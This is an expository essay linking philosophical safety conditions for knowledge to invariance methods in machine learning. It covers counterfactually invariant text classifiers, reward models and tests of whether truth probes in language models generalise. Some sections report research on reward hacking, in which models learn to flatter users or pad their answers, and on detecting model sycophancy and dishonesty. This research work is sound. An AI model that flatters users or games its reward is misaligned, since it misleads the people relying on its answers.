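Several philosophers explain what goes wrong for Henry with a *safety* condition, under which a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, they usually express this with possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any world close to the actual one, while Duncan Pritchard allows none in the closest worlds and a few in those slightly further away.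 Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at a façade.

Safety resembles invariance, with possible worlds in place of environments, but a belief is safe only if it couldn't easily be wrong, while an invariant feature only needs to have the same relationship to the label in every environment. In Colored MNIST, shape is right 75 percent of the time in every environment, so it is invariant, but a belief based on it could easily be wrong. A blood test that is right 99 percent of the time at one hospital and 99.9 percent at another isn't invariant, yet most people would much rather rely on it than on a feature that is right 75 percent of the time everywhere.

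High accuracy and invariance together still don't guarantee safety. Suppose someone believes their lottery ticket has lost only because the odds of winning are so low. They are almost certainly right, and would be just as likely to be right in any draw with the same odds. But Pritchard (2020) points out in *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* that a losing player could easily have won, because only a few balls had to fall differently. Reading the result in a reliable newspaper is a safe basis for the same belief. Safety depends on how similar the worlds where the belief is wrong are to the actual one, while ICP and IRM only compare probabilities.

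Safety also applies to one belief on one occasion, while invariance applies to a rule over many. Smith's method of counting the coins of whoever the president says will get the job might work equally well at every company. Occasionally the president will be wrong but the person who gets the job will happen to have the same number of coins, so a lucky answer counts as a success for the method. Pritchard calls this *intervening* luck, in which something comes between a person's grounds and the fact but the belief turns out true anyway. Henry's luck is *environmental* because he really does see a barn, but his surroundings make a mistake likely. Comparing environments can reveal Henry's kind of luck, but it can't pick out single lucky answers like Smith's.

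According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson accepts that safety is circular, because which cases count as similar depends partly on when we are willing to say that someone knows. So we can't use safety as a procedure for deciding who knows what. An invariance test is circular in the same way if people choose the environments to get rid of features they already dislike.

Another shared problem is how narrowly to describe the basis of a belief. Eyesight in general is less reliable than eyesight for large, close objects in good light. Similarly, fever fails the invariance test across the two towns, but fever in people who have taken no medicine passes it. Almost any basis becomes reliable if it is described narrowly enough. For example, seeing the front of a barn in a district without façades never leads to a mistake, but Henry can't tell whether he is in such a district.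 Williamson doesn't require people to be able to tell their methods apart, but a model can use a narrower feature only if its input contains the information that distinguishes that feature from the broader one.

Even a safe belief can fall short of knowledge. In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2012) argues that knowledge has two separate requirements. It must not be lucky, and it must come from the person's ability. In Pritchard's example, Temp reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose reading varies at random. A hidden helper always adjusts the heating to match the reading, so Temp is always right. The reading causes the temperature, has a stable relation to it and is excellent evidence for it, but Pritchard denies that Temp knows the temperature. The difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether to wear a coat. It matters more when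 a school makes a model's predictions come true by refusing to teach the children the model has marked as unlikely to read.

Not all philosophers agree that knowledge has to be safe. Zhao (2025), in *Safety and Future Dependence*, argues that either some knowledge is unsafe or the safety account has an implausible consequence. So even if invariance closely matched safety, that would not settle whether good reasons must be invariant.

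### Degrees of invariance

A defender can reply that invariance comes in degrees. Woodward, in *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, compares two causal relations. Shooting someone through the heart at close range would kill them in almost any weather and whatever their income. Dropping a piece of paper from a tall building makes it land in a particular spot, but a slightly different wind would have carried it elsewhere. The first relation holds under many more background conditions, so it is more useful in new situations. Woodward also says a generalization can be invariant even if it holds only in a limited region or period.

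Under this reply, symptoms can still count as good features. Fever is a good sign of flu among people who haven't taken medicine, and a barn front is a good sign of a barn in places where nobody builds façades. Doctors already think this way when they ask what a patient has taken. The drawback is that a feature is good only over a certain range, and anyone who uses it has to know whether they are still within that range. A single pass or fail from ICP doesn't provide this information, although testing a feature on progressively more varied groups of environments could provide some of it.

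Treating invariance as a matter of degree doesn't solve the problem of injustice. If prejudice is the same everywhere, skin colour's relation to the outcome is more invariant than fever's across all existing societies, so skin colour would count as the better reason. Woodward can reply that the relation would still fail in a society without racism. That is true, and it matters if we want to know whether Samantha's illiteracy is inevitable. But it doesn't explain why it is wrong to turn her away from school, which would be no more acceptable if racism could never end.

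### Necessary but not sufficient

The other reply is that every good reason must be invariant, but not every invariant feature is a good reason. Moonlight and skin colour are then not counterexamples, because a further requirement can exclude them where necessary. Pritchard's account of knowledge has the same form, with safety as one requirement and ability as another. But on this reply, invariance can't replace human judgment, because people have to supply the further requirement, which in Samantha's case is a moral one.

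Fever is still a counterexample, because it is a good reason to suspect flu in both towns but fails the test across them. A defender of the test can add the medicine to the data or narrow the range of places the test covers. Such a repair should usually be possible, since we could learn nothing about the next patient from a sign whose meaning changed unpredictably from place to place.

It is still plausible that a good reason must be stable under some description, over the range in which people use it. But someone who thinks that prediction is enough can accept this too, because accuracy on held-out patients indicates accuracy on new patients only if the relation between the features and the disease stays roughly the same.

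## Invariance in text classifiers and language models

People can name things that shouldn't affect a text classifier, even though they often can't list the features a good one should use. A program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable shouldn't change its answer when someone replaces "Mexican" with "Indian". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of check into a mathematical condition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Other researchers have since used it to train models that score chatbots' answers. Stability also matters for the newer claim that language models contain an internal signal of whether a statement is true.

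### Changing one attribute of a text

Let X be a text, Y its label and Z an attribute that someone has decided should not matter, such as the cuisine. X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had been z and nothing else had changed. *Counterfactual invariance* to Z requires a predictor f to give every such version of a text the same output:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases that have probability zero. This is a condition on single texts, whereas ICP and IRM compare whole environments. Data from one environment are therefore enough, provided that they include a record of Z. The condition also lets a classifier use effects of the label, which a search for causal parents would exclude.

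We never observe both a review and its counterfactual version, so we can't directly check whether a predictor meets the definition. Veitch and colleagues instead derived patterns that every counterfactually invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. Which pattern applies depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

| How the data arise | Example | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
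| The label influences the text | A critic's rating shapes the review; Z is the film's genre | Among texts with the same label, predictions are independent of Z |
| The text influences the label, and a hidden cause links Z to the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; Z is whether it is favourable | Predictions are independent of Z overall |
| The text influences the label, and the way people selected the examples links Z to the label | The same, but the data include only some reviews | Among texts with the same label, predictions are independent of Z, if the link is purely spurious |

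Suppose 80 of 100 comedy reviews and 40 of 100 horror reviews are positive. A perfect classifier has the first pattern, because its answer depends only on the label. It doesn't have the second, because it classifies 80 percent of the comedy reviews as positive but only 40 percent of the horror reviews. Forcing it to classify the same share of each genre as positive would cause at least 40 mistakes in the 200 reviews.

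The reverse is true for helpfulness votes. Books might get kinder reviews than clothes, and book buyers might also vote more generously. A classifier that ignores how favourable a review is can then give favourable and unfavourable reviews the same scores overall. But among reviews with many votes, the unfavourable ones are less likely to be about books, so they are more likely to have earned their votes by being detailed. Within this group, the scores of the two kinds should therefore differ.

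These patterns are necessary for invariance but don't guarantee it. Changing the genre might raise some predictions and lower others by the same amount, which would leave the averages equal. The method can also discard useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews that are more helpful, but a predictor that must ignore enthusiasm can't use the extra length that comes from it.

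### Experiments with reviews

Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT with a penalty for departing from one pattern or the other. In an artificial test, they replaced "the" and "a" in some product reviews with marked versions such as "thexxxxx", and made the marks correlate with the score. A reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the right penalty here compares reviews with the same label. With that penalty, adding or removing the marks changed 1.4 percent of the model's answers, compared with 2.8 percent at best with the other penalty.

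They also used real Amazon reviews, with the star rating as Z. In one task the model predicted whether readers found a review helpful, and in another whether the product had the tag "Clothing". They swapped favourable and unfavourable adjectives to see whether the predictions changed. The penalty that matched the causal direction made the predictions more stable in both tasks. The mismatched penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive to the swaps than it was without a penalty.

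The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between rating and label changed. Without any penalty, the helpfulness classifier did worse than guessing once the correlation reversed strongly. The penalized models were slightly less accurate on familiar data because they no longer used the correlation.

The method enforces a person's decision that an attribute is irrelevant, rather than discovering that it is. Veitch and colleagues accept that each analyst must judge whether a dependence is spurious. For example, using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable in one application but not in another. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests IRM on text classification with environments that the researchers made by varying the strength of the shortcut, so they also had to know what the shortcut was.

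### Reward models that favour length or flattery

A *reward model* gives a score to each answer that a language model might produce. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual formula, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

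A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88 percent, and equal scores correspond to 50 percent. If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores, and the language model learns to produce them.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalties of Veitch and colleagues to this problem. One version requires the scores to have the same distribution for every value of the unwanted attribute. The other requires this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

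To test flattery, the researchers wrote questions in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80 percent of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test question. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7 percent of the questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.6 percent with the overall penalty and 19.8 percent with the separate one. Judging by the table above, the separate penalty may have done better because the researchers placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label influences the text.

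This is weak evidence about flattery, however. In Wang and colleagues' template, the user's suggestion is always correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can break a verbal habit, but not that the model would contradict a user who is wrong.

The separate penalty sometimes did worse than the overall penalty. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic. On restaurant reviews, the separate penalty nearly eliminated the bias towards the topic and raised accuracy to at least 97 percent. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, it lowered average accuracy from 74 to 58 percent, while the overall penalty raised it to 88 percent. In a test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the average bias score was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084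 with the separate penalty and 0.058 with the overall penalty.

In all these tests, the researchers named the unwanted attribute. They add in a footnote that the "true" causal relations they want the model to learn are those the user believes to be true.

### Naming what should matter instead

It is hard to list everything that shouldn't affect a score. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore start from what should. Their method, Crome, has three steps:

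1. A large language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to make one of these attributes better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The researchers pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. The reward model learns to give both the same score, whatever their length or style.

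The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

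Across six combinations of model and training method, Crome's average score was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. Crome did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations, and on hard chat in three. It beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording or irrelevant addition, but its accuracy was about 20 percent lower on those altered inputs than on the originals.

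Labeling the pairs as ties assumes that neither answer has any merit as a reply to an unrelated question. This is sometimes false, because instructions for making a weapon are a worse reply to any question than a cake recipe. The large gains in safety suggest that the faulty assumption did little harm in practice.

Crome works without a list of the bad attributes, but it relies on a language model to list the good ones. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the link between those good attributes and quality would stay the same if other people did the labelling. This is plausible for correct arithmetic but less so for tone, because people disagree about it.

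*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) measures how well an answer matches the intention of the question by trying to predict the question from the answer. Adding this signal raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6 percent. The signal should help against padding unrelated to the question, but it may not catch flattery, because a flattering answer can still be on topic.

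### Do truth directions hold up elsewhere?

When a language model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If researchers fit the weights to statements labelled true or false, they can often use the sum to distinguish true statements from false ones, and they then call the list of weights a *truth direction*. The weights might reflect the statements' topic or wording rather than their truth, so researchers test the probe on other kinds of statement.

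Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It was right 82 percent of the time on that set but only 54 percent on eight others, where chance is 50 percent. When they trained probes on 41 datasets and tested them on kinds of task not included in the training, accuracy rose to about 70 percent, compared with 65 percent when they asked the model whether an answer was correct. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples in each.

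*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Training on a mixture of tasks still led to large losses on a task left out of the mixture, and the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles. But the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In Liu and colleagues' work, one type of probe also did worse on new tasks, scoring 69 percent, compared with 79 percent when its training data included the test datasets.

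Perpendicular directions don't prove that a probe trained on one dataset will fail on another, either. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also found nearly perpendicular directions for three sets of questions in most of the five models tested. But Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that activations barely vary along most of their thousands of dimensions, so differences between probes along those dimensions have little effect on their answers. When they gave more weight to the dimensions that do vary, the angle between two probes predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's data.

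In their own tests on a 70-billion-parameter model, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes did little better than chance at detecting answers the model had changed to please a user. The general direction the researchers extracted also had little influence on the model. Pushing the activations along it made the model slightly worse at choosing correct answers, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth helped. A direction can therefore be stable across many topics without being what the model uses to answer.

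Some transfer clearly isn't due to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier that sees only the words. When both were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller and tested on Spanish translations, the word classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, they scored 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

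Negation causes similar reversals. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". Early-layer probes classified these almost perfectly but got nearly all the negated statements backwards. Middle-layer probes handled both. Counting was harder for the probes. One trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Asking the model whether the statement was correct also changed the directions the probes found. The models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

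In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on altered statements, so a failure couldn't be due to using an old probe on unfamiliar text. They added typos, negated the statements, reordered the words or translated them into French or Spanish. Before these changes, one model's probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like typical training text, even for questions a model could answer correctly in their original form.

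### Truth or what people believe

A direction that passed all these tests might still track what most people believe, because on most topics people believe what is true. The table gives made-up figures for two directions on sets of 100 statements.

| Statements | Direction that tracks truth | Direction that tracks common belief |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 95 right | 95 right |
| Chemical elements | 95 right | 95 right |
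| Popular misconceptions | 95 right | 5 right |

The directions are equally accurate and stable across the first two sets, so neither an invariance test nor an accuracy test can distinguish them. The general reason, given in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), is that if two labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other. Only examples on which the labels differ can show which one the probe tracks.

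Ying and colleagues built such a set. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement would go against what the user expected, and labeled true statements as lies. With those labels, a probe that tracked only truth should have an AUC near 0, and one that tracked only expectations should have an AUC near 1. Ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, but it can't be tracking plain truth, since false statements are labeled honest in this set.

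Historical falsehoods provide another way to separate truth from belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared falsehoods that people in a past era believed, such as the existence of an ether that carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that those people would have rejected. When a model played a person from that era, the probe's scores for the believed falsehoods stayed higher relative to the others, for all 15 characters under two of the methods. This shouldn't happen if the score depends only on whether a statement is true. But the shift was limited. After the model was trained on in-character answers, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

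Probes may also follow the model's own beliefs. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on false facts, and truth probes then tended to classify those facts as true, especially in multiple-choice questions. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) likewise suggests that probes detect what a model believes, and reports that this signal predicts whether the model will retract a wrong answer. The signal could help catch a model that contradicts its own beliefs, but not errors that the model believes. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probes might instead track how coherent or likely a statement is.

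Lopez-Paz proposes using invariance to judge the statements themselves. If a huge body of text repeated that Berlin is the capital of France, a language model would learn to repeat it, but encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers would contradict it. A claim that holds up across independent sources is better supported than one that is merely frequent. Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no fixed method for choosing the sources or other changes that a truth should survive. Sources can also share a mistake, as physics books did when they all described the ether.

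The labels have the same weakness. A dataset of true and false statements records what its makers believe, so even the historical falsehoods can separate truth only from past belief, not from what experts believe today. Calculations that nobody has written down partly avoid this problem, because anyone can check the answer by a fixed procedure rather than by opinion. Poulis and colleagues' probes did poorly on such calculations. A probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on sums with three.
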